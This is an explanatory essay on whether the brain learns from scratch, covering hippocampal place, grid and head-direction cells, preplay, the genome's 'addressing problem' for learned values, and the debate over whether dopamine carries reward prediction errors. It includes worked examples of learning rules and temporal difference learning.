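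A commenter on Byrnes's essay made the objection more precise by asking what "randomly initialized" could mean in a brain. Engineers set a network's random weights before training starts, but in a growing brain some connections are still forming while activity strengthens or removes others. The commenter concluded that whether a feature belongs to the initial state or to later refinement is a matter of taste.

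Byrnes answered by imagining a program that performs the same useful computations as the cortex, for the same reasons, and asking whether it might be a learning-from-scratch algorithm. The answer does not depend on when each synapse formed. The commenter agreed that the program might be one, but still expected the real cortex to start with some innate information in its connections, because an animal has so much to learn in so little time. Byrnes cited convolutional networks as evidence that built-in assumptions can speed up learning without any useful starting weights.

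The thought experiment clarifies the claim but doesn't provide a practical way to test it. It also leaves the model closer to the "pretrained" view than Byrnes's language suggests. *On the Role of LGN/V1 Spontaneous Activity as an Innate Learning Pattern* treats spontaneous activity as a kind of inborn training data. If evolution shaped retinal waves to prepare the cortex for sight, then the genome indirectly gives the cortex useful weights before vision begins.

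The two views still differ over how much knowledge could be present by then. A cortex can learn about edges, neighbouring points and the direction of movement from waves, but the waves contain nothing that looks like a face. If a visual cortex that had never received light could distinguish faces from scrambled faces, it could not have learned to do so from the waves. But random wiring might produce a few face-selective neurons, as it did in Baek's network. To refute the model, researchers would therefore also have to show that these neurons, rather than the brainstem's own detectors, guided the newborn's behaviour.

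No finding so far meets that standard. The kittens had orientation-tuned neurons before they could see, but waves or chance wiring could explain these neurons, and their presence does not show that a newborn kitten uses them. The two-month-olds' categories are much richer, but those infants already had weeks of experience. The results from the face-deprived monkeys are evidence against innate knowledge of faces in the cortex, at least in a form that survives a year without seeing faces.

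However, the lack of a refutation is weaker support than it sounds, because scanners detect little in newborns. Films barely activated the visual cortex of the two macaques at 10 and 18 days, so the scans could have missed a small innate face detector there. Recordings from individual neurons in newborn monkeys that had never seen light would be a fairer test.

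## Structure in the hippocampus before experience

Such recordings are easier in young rats, because their eyes stay shut for about two weeks after birth. Researchers have recorded individual neurons in rat pups of this age, mostly in and around the hippocampus and in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, which supplies much of the hippocampus's input. Both regions belong to the Learning Subsystem. Byrnes compares the hippocampus to a memory store that starts out empty, so a map found there before the animal has been anywhere would be hard to reconcile with his account.

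Three kinds of neuron make up most of the rat's map. A place cell fires when the animal is in one spot, and different place cells cover different spots. A grid cell fires at many spots, which form a regular pattern of triangles across the floor. A head-direction cell fires when the head points a certain way, wherever the animal is, and relies on landmarks and the sense of balance.

### The order in which the cells appear

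In 2010 two groups independently recorded these cells in pups that were just starting to leave the nest. Wills, Cacucci and colleagues reported their results in *Development of the Hippocampal Cognitive Map in Preweanling Rats*, and Langston and colleagues worked in the laboratory of Edvard and May-Britt Moser. Both groups got the same results, which Discover's *Yes We Kant* calls great evidence that the findings are reliable.

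The ages below come mainly from a later review, *The development of spatial behaviour and the hippocampal neural representation of space* (Wills, Muessig and Cacucci, 2014). *The Development of the Head Direction System before Eye Opening* (Tan, Bassett and colleagues, 2015) gives the earliest age for head-direction cells, and *A Developmental Switch in Place Cell Accuracy Coincides with Grid Cell Maturation* gives the latest age for grid cells.

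| Cell type | First recorded | Later development |
|---|---|---|
| Head-direction | Day 12, but unstable | Adult-like by days 15 to 16 |
| Place | Day 16, the youngest age tested | Improves for weeks, perhaps until day 45 |
| Grid | Day 20 | Close to the adult number by days 22 to 23 |

Pups with free access to an open area spent almost no time there on day 14, less than 10% of their time on days 15 to 17, and about 30% on day 18. Head-direction cells therefore mature before the pups have explored much, while grid cells appear only after several days of exploring. This timing suggested that the sense of direction is innate and the grid is learned.

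A learning algorithm can produce part of this sequence by itself. In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, Balasubramanian (2026) trained an artificial network to predict its next sensory input from its own movements and incomplete earlier input. The network developed place cells before grid cells, as rats do.

However, grid cells already have some structure before day 20. Guardamagna, Hermansen and colleagues (2026), in *Toroidal topology of grid-cell activity precedes spatial navigation during development*, looked for the grid in the joint activity of many neurons instead of in each cell's firing across a floor. A grid repeats like wallpaper, so the state of the network depends only on where the animal is within one tile of the pattern. An animal that leaves one tile on the right enters the next on the left, and an animal that leaves at the top enters the next at the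 bottom. Joining those matching edges turns the tile into the surface of a doughnut, or torus. Similarly, directions form a ring because a full turn leads back to the start.

Researchers can detect these shapes without knowing where the animal is, even while it sleeps. According to the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, the team recorded up to about 1,000 neurons at once in sleeping pups. Rings were present by day 9 and tori by day 10, before the pups' eyes or ears had opened and before they could walk properly. From about day 15, the maps gradually lined up with landmarks. The late appearance of grid cells in the 2010 studies therefore seems to show when the grid lines up with the room, and the grid itself exists at least ten days earlier.

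### Sequences that precede the journey

When a rat runs along a track, its place cells fire one after another. The same cells often fire again in the same order while it rests, in a burst lasting a fraction of a second. This is called replay, and it probably helps the animal remember the route. In 2011 George Dragoi and Susumu Tonegawa reported that some sequences occur before the journey, which they called preplay. A simple case with five neurons, like the one illustrated in *Internal operations in the hippocampus*, goes as follows:

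1. An animal rests before its first run on a new track. During one burst, the five neurons fire in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5.
2. The animal runs along the track. Neuron 1 turns out to be a place cell for the start of the track, neuron 2 for a spot slightly further on, and so on to the end.
3. The researchers go back to the recording made at rest and find that its order matches the order of places on the track.

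Researchers can't recognise preplay until the third step, and some matches will be accidental. Five neurons can fire in 120 orders. Two of these match the track perfectly, one forwards and one backwards, so one burst in 60 would match by chance if every order were equally likely. The evidence for preplay is that matches happen more often than expected by chance, so it depends on an accurate estimate of the chance rate.

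Silva, Feng and Foster disputed the evidence in 2015. They recorded large groups of place cells in rats and found sequences that matched a track only after the animals had experienced it. Statistical tests can also overcount matches, because bursts are not independent of each other. If a resting hippocampus repeats one sequence 100 times, and that sequence happens to resemble the order of cells on the track the rat runs the next day, a test that treats each burst separately will count this single coincidence as 100 matches.

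Dragoi's laboratory has continued to find preplay in larger recordings. In *Experience of Euclidean geometry sculpts the development and dynamics*, Farooq and Dragoi (2024) recorded between 44 and 99 neurons in each of five normally raised young rats. They calculated the share of matching bursts for each rat and running direction, then compared these shares with chance. This deals with much of the problem, because a frequently repeated sequence that matched by luck might raise the share in one rat but would be unlikely to do so in most of them. But five rats is a small sample, and the result still depends on whether the shuffled data give a fair estimate of chance. *Linking temporal coordination of hippocampal activity to memory function*, a 2023 review, cites preplay as evidence of preconfigured wiring but also notes the challenge from Silva and colleagues. Preplay probably exists, but the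 evidence would be stronger if more of it came from other laboratories.

Some preplay may be planning. In *Hippocampal place cells construct reward related sequences through unexplored space*, rats preplayed a path that they could see but had not visited, if it led to something they wanted. Planning doesn't explain the preplay in Farooq and Dragoi's rats, which slept in a closed box before they had ever been on a track.

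### Rats raised in spheres

An adult rat could have acquired its sequences while exploring other places, so Farooq and Dragoi studied pups in 2019. They found preplay of single locations from day 15 after birth and of whole paths from day 17. At days 23 to 24, experience began to strengthen the sequences as it does in adults.

Muessig, Lasek and colleagues (2019), in *Coordinated Emergence of Hippocampal Replay and Theta Sequences during Post-natal Development*, found slower development. They recorded rats aged 17 to 32 days as they rested after running on a familiar square track. Before day 21, most bursts of activity represented a single location. As the rats grew older, the bursts gradually covered longer stretches of track. Even in the youngest rats, cells that had fired together during a run were more likely to fire together afterwards, but this required more shared firing than in older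 rats. The team suggests that the young hippocampus can connect only cells that represent very similar locations, and that it links separate places into a path once learning becomes easier.

One study looked for paths the rat had not yet run, and the other looked for paths it already knew. In both, whole paths appeared only after pups had started to make short trips from the nest. Even before those trips, a pup could learn something about straight lines from the straight walls, flat floor and corners of a laboratory cage.

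To remove this experience, Farooq and Dragoi (2024) raised rats from birth inside translucent plastic spheres 23 inches across, with their mothers and littermates. At 24 days old, five of these rats ran on a straight track for the first time. They had place cells immediately, and the researchers could work out each rat's position from these cells' activity with a typical error of 5.2 centimetres, compared with 5.3 for rats raised in ordinary cages. The sphere-raised rats had also preplayed the track, although less often.

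Their hippocampus was more limited in other ways. It represented the two ends of the track too similarly. Its bursts during sleep fell into about 13 groups, compared with 18.5 in the cage-raised rats. When the rats then ran on three tracks joined by right angles, the sphere-raised group showed no more track-specific preplay than expected by chance. Four days of running on straight tracks largely removed these differences.

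Farooq and Dragoi conclude that the ability to represent a generic straight path develops in advance, while experience helps the hippocampus tell one path from another. The result rules out straight walls and corners as a necessary source of preplay. But a rat in a sphere still walks from one place to another, so it has experience of curved paths. The researchers also say it is unclear whether ordinary cages enrich the hippocampus or spheres impoverish it.

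### Sequences in tissue that has never sensed anything

Brain organoids, small clumps of neural tissue grown from stem cells, provide a more extreme test because they have no eyes, ears or body. In 2025 van der Molen and colleagues reported that neurons in human and mouse organoids fire in repeated sequences, some rigid and others more flexible. They also found such sequences in slices of cortex from newborn mice, but not in cultures of cortical cells that they had separated and regrown. This suggests that the sequences depend on how developing tissue arranges itself.

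The experiment shows that neurons can fire in a consistent order without any sensory experience. UC Santa Cruz's announcement, *Evidence suggests early developing human brains are preconfigured with instructions* (2025), goes well beyond this evidence by describing such firing patterns as instructions "for understanding the world". An instruction about the world would have to relate the firing order to something outside the tissue, and an organoid cannot show such a relation. The mouse slices also came from the part of the cortex that handles touch, so they provide little evidence about maps in the hippocampus.

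### Innate maps or spare patterns

May-Britt Moser favours the idea of an innate map. She told Baena (2026), in *De viaje por las conexiones eléctricas del cerebro*, that we may have an internal map ready when we start to move and explore. On this view, preplay is part of that map, and the animal knows something about space before experiencing it.

Another possibility is that the hippocampus produces a stock of arbitrary sequences, which experience then links to places. Neurons 1 to 5 fire in order because of how they happen to be connected. When the rat enters a new track, the first landmark activates neuron 1, and the existing connections make neuron 2 the easiest to activate next. The sequence matches the track afterwards, but it would have matched a different track equally well if the rat had gone there instead.

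*Intrinsic dynamics of randomly clustered networks generate place fields and preplay* uses a simulation to show that this could work. The simulated neurons belong to randomly chosen clusters with strong internal connections, and nothing in the wiring represents space. Given only simple landmark signals, the network produces realistic place cells and preplay. It does this best when the clusters are mostly separate but overlap enough for activity to pass between them. The paper calls the patterns "pluripotent" because they could come to represent many different experiences.

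Arbitrary patterns are easily compatible with learning from scratch. An engineer can give a memory system blank, numbered pages, and the numbers make it easier to store a story in order, but they contain none of the story.

The two accounts can be tested by moving an animal between rooms. The relations between cells should stay the same everywhere if they represent space itself, but if they are arbitrary, two place cells could fire in neighbouring places in one room and in distant places in another. Place cells in adult rats behave in the second way. In normally raised pups, place cells responded to all three tracks in much the same way at day 16 but distinguished them clearly by days 24 to 25. The early similarity might be due to an innate template for any straight path or to a young network having few patterns available.

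Another test is whether the same cells can represent something other than space. In 2017 Dmitriy Aronov, Rhino Nevers and David Tank trained rats to change the pitch of a sound with a joystick. Cells in the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex fired at particular pitches, and some of them were also place or grid cells. This favours a general-purpose stock, at least in adults. A stricter test would be to record a pup's sequences at rest and then present the pup with a series of sounds or smells instead of a track. If the existing sequences matched that series as often as they match tracks, it would be hard to call them knowledge of space.

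### When the store begins to fill

*Learning to remember*, a 2014 review, raised the possibility that the infant hippocampus is too immature to support early memories and that infants rely on another mechanism. In 2025 Tristan Yates and colleagues tested this by scanning the brains of 26 awake infants, aged about 4 to 25 months, as they looked at pictures. The infants later saw each of these pictures beside a new one. The hippocampus had been more active when the infants first saw the pictures they later looked at for longer, which suggests that it helped store them.

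The effect was clearest in infants over a year old, so the hippocampus may contribute little to this kind of memory before then. This gradual start is compatible with Byrnes's comparison, but it is also compatible with an innate map, because remembering a particular picture is a different ability from having a framework for space.

A memory store can have many connections even when it is empty. *We remember little to nothing of early childhood* (McLain, 2026) describes a mouse study in which the networks of the hippocampus were highly connected early in life and became more precise later.

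### Why the sense of direction is harder to explain

Head-direction cells, unlike place cells, keep the same relationships to one another when a rat changes rooms. A cell that fired when the rat faced north may start to fire when it faces east, but all the others shift by the same angle, so two cells whose preferred directions are 30 degrees apart stay 30 degrees apart.

Most models explain this with a ring attractor, a network whose cells behave as if they sat in a circle. Cells that represent similar directions excite each other and inhibit those that represent different directions, so the network settles into a single bump of activity. When the head turns, signals about the speed of the turn push the bump round the circle. Landmarks correct any error that builds up.

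Bassett, Wills and Cacucci (2018), in *Self-Organized Attractor Dynamics in the Developing Head Direction Circuit*, found signs of such a ring in the thalamus of 12-day-old rats. The cells did not yet keep a steady direction relative to the box, but pairs of them kept fixed relations with each other. At days 13 and 14, the bump moved smoothly in the same direction as the head but not far enough, so it drifted. In a small box, the pups could use the corners to correct the drift, even with their eyes closed. Vision took over within about a day of eye opening. When Tan and colleagues moved a white card to the opposite side of a pup's surroundings, the cells' directions followed it.

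Experience evidently determines which cell stands for which direction in a given room. But before the animal can see, the order of the ring already matches the order of real directions, and a turn to the left moves the bump the correct way. This looks like useful knowledge about the world.

Byrnes's best defence is that the knowledge may come from the Steering Subsystem. Bassett and colleagues trace the ring to a loop between the tegmental nuclei in the brainstem and the mammillary nuclei in the hypothalamus, whose connections are complete by about day 10. The thalamus and cortex could then receive a ready-made direction signal, just as they receive signals from the eye. This would fit the two-part model well, but the evidence is indirect. Liu, Si and Herrmann (2026), in *A self-organizing developmental framework for the head direction ring attractor*, point out that the recordings from young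 animals come from regions downstream of the loop.

Liu and colleagues also show how a ring might form without a genetic blueprint. Their simulated loop starts with 400 randomly connected neurons. Waves of activity travel through them because a neuron that has just fired is briefly harder to activate. Connections between neurons that fire close together grow stronger, much as retinal waves might train the visual cortex. Later, inhibition turns the travelling wave into a stable bump. The researchers do build in some structure, though, by arranging the inhibition according to each neuron's position on the ring and fixing some of the connections between the two halves of the loop in advance.

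Real pups might also learn from moving. The review by Wills and colleagues notes that rats respond weakly to rotation a day or two after birth and start to pivot on the spot at day 3. A pup has therefore had several days of practice at turning before the earliest rings appear on day 9. Bassett and colleagues argue that the ring's structure does not come from sensory learning, but their evidence mainly excludes vision and landmarks. Preventing pups from turning, or blocking the signals from their organs of balance, would show whether the ring needs this experience.

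The grid cells' torus is harder to assign to the Steering Subsystem, because Guardamagna and colleagues found it in the entorhinal cortex. It could count as architecture, like the convolutional network's built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. A torus suits any two-dimensional surface an animal can cross, and it contains no information about a particular place. There is also no sign that a 10-day-old pup uses it.

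A 16-day-old pup may be different. The 2014 review describes pups of this age that left their littermates on a round platform and came back by a shorter route than they had taken out, even in the dark and with the smells and sounds of the other pups removed. To do this, a pup has to keep track of its direction and distance, and it has had very little experience of open space. If silencing the entorhinal cortex on a pup's first outing made it lose its way, while its brainstem still signalled direction normally, the cortex would be helping the pup navigate almost as soon as it needed to. Byrnes would then have to show that the pup had learned this skill in the nest.

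## How evaluation signals shape learned wants

In the two-part model, evaluation signals produce preferences, such as a rat pup's preference for its nest over the far corner of a room. A map of the room would not create that preference by itself. The signals have to act on whatever the learning regions have come to represent.

### The addressing problem

The genome cannot link fear to the cortical neurons that will represent a hawk, but it can link fear to a dark shape growing overhead, which is a good enough stand-in. Debt has no similar stand-in because it has no shape, sound or smell. People may discover a debt through a letter, a phone call or a sum in their head, and the neurons that come to represent it depend on what else they have learned. Friendship poses the same problem for the genome, yet people still dread debt and value their friends.

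In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), AI alignment researcher Alex Turner extends the argument. He imagines engineers who want an artificial network to value trees. Before training, they cannot write a program to count the trees in the trained network's model of the world, because they don't know which units will represent trees. Turner infers that the genome likewise cannot build a circuit that fires only when a person thinks about death, family or cheating on a partner. It could build a detector for cute faces, since signals from the retina arrive along predictable fibres.

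Concepts might still form in predictable places. If the concept of a person always formed at the same spot relative to the visual areas, a fibre could grow there. Turner replies that the cortex develops very differently in people born blind, so the fibre would miss its target and they would not care about other people, but they do. Ratan Murty and Kanwisher found that people born blind have a face-selective area in about the usual place, which weakens Turner's argument because it shows that some categories do have a rough location. Even so, such an area contains a huge number of neurons, and a fibre that reached it would still have to connect to the few that represent a friend.

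Turner first estimated a less than 4% chance that the genome had solved this problem for several interesting kinds of thought. He raised the estimate to 8% after a conversation and later cut it to 3%. These numbers are his subjective estimates and do not come from data.

*The heritability of human values* objects that genes clearly influence adult values. But genes could do this without locating any concept, by making an innate drive stronger in some people than in others. A commenter on that essay guesses that describing the brain's innate reward circuits would take thousands of lines of code, and describing everything an adult likes and wants would take millions or billions.

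A commenter on Byrnes's series proposed a compromise in which a learning circuit starts with some connection strengths already set. A flinching circuit like this would work passably on the first day and improve with practice. The commenter doubted that simple reflexes could explain how newborn Virginia opossums climb into their mother's pouch and latch onto a teat after only 11 to 13 days in the womb. Byrnes thought a newborn might manage something similar by moving towards a stronger smell and turning when it hits an obstacle.

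He did not rule out preset connections, and offered a possible case from fruit flies, in which some output neurons of a learning circuit receive signals that seem to bypass its random mixing stage. He would bet against them in humans, but said that if they existed, learning from scratch would be false and little else would change. Nearly all the information in the adult circuit would still come from learning, and the genome still could not depend on any particular neuron keeping its meaning.

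That is a large concession about the model's best-known claim. It also shows that Byrnes's account of wants rests on a weaker assumption than learning from scratch, namely that the things people care about have no fixed location in the brain.

### How a learned predictor finds the address

Byrnes's solution is a learning circuit that finds the right neurons by itself. Marblestone gave Patel the example of an insect that skitters towards someone and makes them flinch. The brainstem circuit behind the flinch responds only to crude features, such as small size, dark colour and fast movement. Elsewhere, perhaps in the amygdala, a group of neurons receives signals from the cortex and learns to predict the flinch. Cortical neurons that tend to be active just before a flinch, including those that represent spiders, gain influence over the prediction. The words "there's a spider on your back" can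 later activate the same neurons and make the person shudder without anything touching them.

Marblestone explains friendship in a similar way. The Steering Subsystem innately detects some crude signs of friendliness. The cortical neurons that matter for friendship are whichever ones help predict those signs, so they don't have to be identified in advance.

A learned predictor of this kind handles three signals:

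- **Context** is everything the predictor can use as a clue, including sights, sounds, plans and abstract ideas. Much of it can be irrelevant, because the predictor learns to ignore what doesn't help.
- **Output** is the prediction itself, which can start a reaction early.
- **The supervisor** is a later signal that shows what the output should have been.

Synapses, the connections between neurons, could learn this with a three-factor rule, in which the change depends on all three signals and their timing. A simple version is

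Δw = α × x × (t − y)

where Δw is the change in a connection's strength, x is the activity of the context neuron, y is the output, t is the supervisor's signal and α is the learning rate. Suppose a "spider" neuron is active (x = 1), the predictor's output is 0.2, the flinch arrives at full strength (t = 1) and the learning rate is 0.5. The connection strengthens by 0.5 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.4. A silent context neuron (x = 0) keeps its old connection, and nothing changes once the output matches the supervisor.

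Because the supervisory signal arrives late, each synapse has to keep some trace of its recent activity. Sho Yagishita, Haruo Kasai and colleagues found evidence of this in slices of mouse striatum in 2014. Dopamine enlarged recently active synapses only if it arrived between 0.3 and 2 seconds after the activity. This is good evidence for a three-factor rule in the striatum, though not for Byrnes's claim about what the synapses predict.

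The supervisor in this rule specifies the right output. When an animal tries out actions, it usually gets only a score. Granato, Cartoni and colleagues (2021), in *A computational model of representation learning in the brain cortex*, use a rule for that case:

Δw = α × (r − r̄) × (y − p) × x

Here r is the reward, r̄ is the expected reward, y is 1 if the output neuron fired and 0 if it did not, and p is the probability that it would fire. If an unlikely action brings more reward than expected, both brackets are positive, so the connection that led to that action strengthens.

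Granato and colleagues applied this rule to a simulated visual area as well as a motor one, because dopamine reaches much of the cortex. The simulation sorted pictures best when its visual area learned from both reward and the patterns in the pictures. If the brain works like this, evaluation signals affect what an animal notices as well as what it wants.

Two commenters on Turner's essay proposed other solutions. One suggested "proxy matching", in which a crude innate circuit picks out a better learned circuit and gradually gives way to it. The commenter's example was imprinting in chicks. Proxy matching is close to Byrnes's proposal, except that Byrnes's innate circuit can always overrule the learned one.

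The other commenter pointed out that evolution was regulating body states such as hunger long before complex brains existed. The genome could therefore attach goals to signals from inside the body and leave the brain to learn how to control them. This works well for hunger, but Turner did not see how it would help explain love for one's family.

### Reward prediction error

One of Byrnes's predictors estimates how good or bad a thought or situation is overall, which he calls its valence. Rewards often arrive long after the actions that earned them, so this predictor has to learn from its own later predictions as well as from rewards. Temporal difference learning, a standard method in AI, does this by calculating a reward prediction error:

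δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the current situation and s′ is the next one. V is the value of a situation, meaning the reward the learner expects from then on, and r is the reward received on the way from s to s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. After each step, the learner adds α × δ to V(s).

In the following example, a person sees a cake, bites it and receives a reward of 1. The learning rate is 0.5, γ is 1, and both values start at 0.

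| Trial | Error on going from seeing to biting | New value of seeing | Error on tasting | New value of biting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

On the first trial only biting gains value, because the person did not yet expect anything good when they saw the cake. On the second, biting is already worth 0.5, so the error when the person goes from seeing to biting is 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. The value of seeing rises by half of that error. The taste then produces an error of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which raises the value of biting to 0.75.

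After many trials, both values approach 1 and both errors approach 0. The surprise moves to the moment the cake appears. If cakes turn up unpredictably in a situation with a value of 0, the error on seeing one equals the value of seeing it, so that error grows as the person learns. If the fourth cake were wax, the error at the bite would be 0 − 0.875 = −0.875.

Textbooks usually define value as the expected sum of all future rewards. Byrnes thinks the brain predicts something closer to the next reward or punishment, whenever it comes. He points out that a stubbed toe that hurts for 40 seconds doesn't seem twice as bad afterwards as one that hurts for 20. The two definitions give the same value in the cake example because it has only one reward.

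### Whether dopamine carries the error

In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded midbrain dopamine neurons in monkeys that received drops of juice. At first the neurons fired when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned that a signal came before the juice, the neurons fired at the signal instead. If no juice followed, their firing dipped at the moment the juice was due. The cake example produces the same pattern.

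*Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* also cites causal evidence from experiments that used light to control dopamine neurons and test their role in learning. It notes that dopamine changes the strength of the connections from cortex to striatum, where Byrnes places most of his learned predictors.

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, argued that earlier experiments could not distinguish this theory from a rival. In the rival theory, an animal that receives a reward looks back for its cause, and dopamine signals that an event matters enough for the animal to learn what caused it. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* describes the rival theory's central calculation, which subtracts the average strength of a cue's memory trace across all times from its strength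 at the time of rewards. As an invented example, a tone with a trace of 0.8 at rewards and 0.1 on average would score 0.7, while a hum that never stops would score 0.

Jeong and colleagues measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens of mice in eleven tests for which the two theories make different predictions. In the simplest test, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. A prediction error should be largest for the first drops and shrink slightly as the mice come to expect sugar. Instead, the dopamine response grew in every mouse, even though the mice had licked eagerly from the first drop.

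In another test, mice learned that sugar came 3 seconds after a tone began, and the researchers then permanently lengthened the delay to 9 seconds. The mice soon adjusted their licking. If later rewards count for less, their dopamine response to the tone should have fallen, but it did not fall significantly. The response had also appeared long before the mice began to lick in anticipation. When the sugar stopped coming, the response persisted well after the mice had stopped licking.

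Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) defended prediction error with a different experiment in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. Mice first learned that an odour led to water 75% of the time. Over five sessions, their dopamine response to the water shrank while their response to the odour grew, much as in the monkeys. The researchers then gave two groups extra water between these trials, without warning for one group of 11 mice and after a new odour for another group of 12.

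The original odour came before half of the rewards in both groups, so looking back from the rewards doesn't distinguish them. But only the mice that received water without warning licked less at that odour. Their dopamine response to it also fell sharply, compared with a much smaller fall in the other group.

Prediction error can explain the difference. The response to an odour is the value just after it appears minus the value of waiting just before. Water that comes without warning makes waiting more valuable. In a made-up example, if the odour is worth 0.75 and the value of waiting rises from 0 to 0.3, the response falls from 0.75 to 0.45. When a new odour announces the extra water, waiting is worth less than when the water comes without warning.

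This explanation depends on how the simulated mouse divides up the time between trials. A version that ignores that time predicts no change in either group, and one with perfect timing predicts a fall in both. A theory this flexible can fit many results. Qian and colleagues partly answer this worry by showing that artificial networks trained on prediction errors develop a division of time similar to the one that worked best.

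The other side's reply, *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026), suggests that the mice may have treated the two odours that came before water as equivalent. If so, every reward in the second group would still follow what the mice treated as the same cue, and this could protect what they had learned about the first odour.

*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate problem with the standard theory, which treats the learning rate as a number modellers are free to choose, like the 0.5 in the cake example. Mice that waited a minute between trials took an average of 94 trials to learn that a tone led to sugar, while mice that waited ten minutes took 8.8. The dopamine response to the tone emerged after 36 trials in the first group and 3.6 in the second.

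Both groups therefore needed about the same total time to learn, even though one had only a tenth as many trials. Mice learning to fear a shock followed the same rule. A modeller could reproduce it by making the learning rate proportional to the time between rewards. The backward-looking theory predicts that proportionality, but the formula for δ does not require it. *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* (Balsam, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) offers a third account, in which learning depends on how much a cue reveals about when the reward will come.

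Prediction error still explains much about dopamine, but it no longer looks like a complete account, even in the nucleus accumbens. Like Byrnes, Jeong and colleagues assume that some things, such as sugar, matter to an animal innately and that others come to matter through learning. If they are right, Byrnes would have to change how the predictors in his model learn, but he could keep the innate source of value.

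An experiment on rats is harder for him to explain. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, researchers activated dopamine neurons with light while rats learned which events followed which. The rats learned only what came after each cue, and the cues did not become valuable in themselves. If dopamine usually works this way, something else must make the thought of cake attractive.

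### Dopamine neurons with other signals

Byrnes's scheme needs many different teaching signals, since a predictor of salivation has to learn from salivation and a predictor of freezing from freezing. In 2019 Ben Engelhard, Ilana Witten and colleagues recorded more than 300 dopamine neurons in mice navigating a virtual maze, and found groups that also responded to things like movement and position. Byrnes at first took this variety as support for his separate teaching signals, but withdrew the argument after the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw persuaded him that the result had another explanation. He still cites dopamine neurons that fire when something unpleasant happens, because he would expect to find predictors of bodily reactions in most of the areas they reach.

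*Melanocortin 4 receptor-expressing neurons in the lateral stripe of the striatum* describes a small part of the mouse striatum where dopamine rises when the animal eats a sugar pellet or receives a shock. Expected and unexpected pellets had the same effect, and omitting an expected pellet did not change dopamine. A light that predicted a shock raised dopamine, but a tone that predicted a pellet did not. Dopamine in this area therefore does not carry a reward prediction error for food. This dopamine signal could be the kind of specialised signal that Byrnes's model needs, but he allows dopamine to carry either the supervisor's signal or the error, so many other patterns would have fit his model equally well.

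Zebra finches provide a clearer example of a dopamine evaluation signal for something other than food or pain. A young male learns his song by copying an adult. In 2016 Vikram Gadagkar, Jesse Goldberg and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons that project to the part of the striatum involved in song. As the finches sang, the team played a distorting sound over one syllable on some renditions. The neurons fired less after a distorted syllable, and more when the expected distortion did not come. Their firing seemed to reflect whether the song had gone better or worse than predicted, although the birds received no reward for singing well.

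This resembles Byrnes's imaginary bird, whose brainstem judges its attempts to sing. But a zebra finch must learn from an adult how its song should sound. Yael Mandelblat-Cerf, Michale Fee and colleagues reported in 2014 that a region of the finch's pallium sends signals about singing errors to the area that contains the dopamine neurons. Since the pallium is part of the Learning Subsystem, that subsystem seems to do some of the judging. This finding fits a strict division between learner and teacher less well than it fits the 2016 paper by Marblestone, Wayne and Kording, which allowed for one brain area generating the cost function for another. Byrnes could reply that the drive to match an adult's song is innate even though the song is learned.

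### From a thought to a verdict

Byrnes combines these parts into a loop that he thinks runs constantly in every mammal:

1. **A thought arises in the cortex.** It may be a memory, a plan or an intention to stand up. The senses and what the person already knows limit the options, so nobody can decide to see a cat that isn't there.
2. **Learned predictors score it.** Most of the striatum estimates the thought's valence. Parts of the striatum and amygdala predict specific things, such as a salty taste, tears, goosebumps or the release of a stress hormone. Byrnes calls the full set of predictions a scorecard.
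3. **The Steering Subsystem reaches a verdict.** Its fixed circuits combine the scorecard with their own information about pain, hunger, taste and so on. They may accept the predicted valence or replace it.
4. **The cortex keeps or drops the thought.** A good verdict strengthens the thought, which can then move muscles and lead to further thoughts. A bad verdict makes way for another one.
5. **The predictors learn.** The Steering Subsystem sends back what each prediction should have been.

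The scorecard solves the addressing problem because it always has the same entries. A circuit in the hypothalamus doesn't need access to the concept of debt if it receives a standard signal that predicts distress.

The Steering Subsystem accepts the predicted valence most of the time. Byrnes gives the example of someone who feels cold and walks upstairs to fetch a sweater. For half a minute nothing pleasant happens, but the predictors keep giving the plan a good score, and the person keeps walking. The warmth of the sweater then provides an evaluation that doesn't depend on the prediction. If the thought stays the same and the Steering Subsystem accepts its score, the predictor receives its own output back as the target, so there is no error to learn from. When the Steering Subsystem overrides the score, it gives the predictor a new target.

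Byrnes applies this to the psychiatrist David Burns, who lost his fear of heights as a schoolboy by standing at the top of a 12-foot ladder. He was terrified for about 15 minutes, and then the fear suddenly vanished. Byrnes suggests that the predictors kept signaling fear until a brainstem circuit shut the reaction down, and that the mismatch retrained them. He admits this is speculation piled on speculation.

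Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge provided better evidence for overrides in 2013. Their rats learned to avoid a lever that appeared just before a squirt of extremely salty water into their mouths. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats crave salt. When the lever next appeared, the rats approached and nibbled it, though they had never tasted salt while craving it.

A single stored value, like those in the cake example, would have stayed negative until the rats tasted the salt again. Byrnes proposes that one predictor still rated the lever as bad while another predicted a salty taste, and a circuit sensitive to the lack of salt overrode the first predictor. The experiment shows that a change in the body can instantly reverse a learned aversion, but not where in the brain this happens. The reversal could also have happened in the cortex, if the rats recalled what the lever led to.

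The evidence for the other steps is uneven:

| Step | What researchers have measured | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Thoughts come one after another | At a fork in a maze, a rat's hippocampal cells represent one path and then the other | All decisions involve proposing and dropping whole thoughts in this way |
| Predictors score each thought | Dopamine changes synapses in the striatum, and its release reflects what the animal has learned | There are hundreds of separate predictors, each with its own supervisor |
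| The Steering Subsystem accepts or replaces the score | A craving for salt can instantly reverse an aversion | Fixed circuits in the hypothalamus or brainstem do this |
| A verdict keeps or removes the thought | Very little | One signal does this throughout the cortex |

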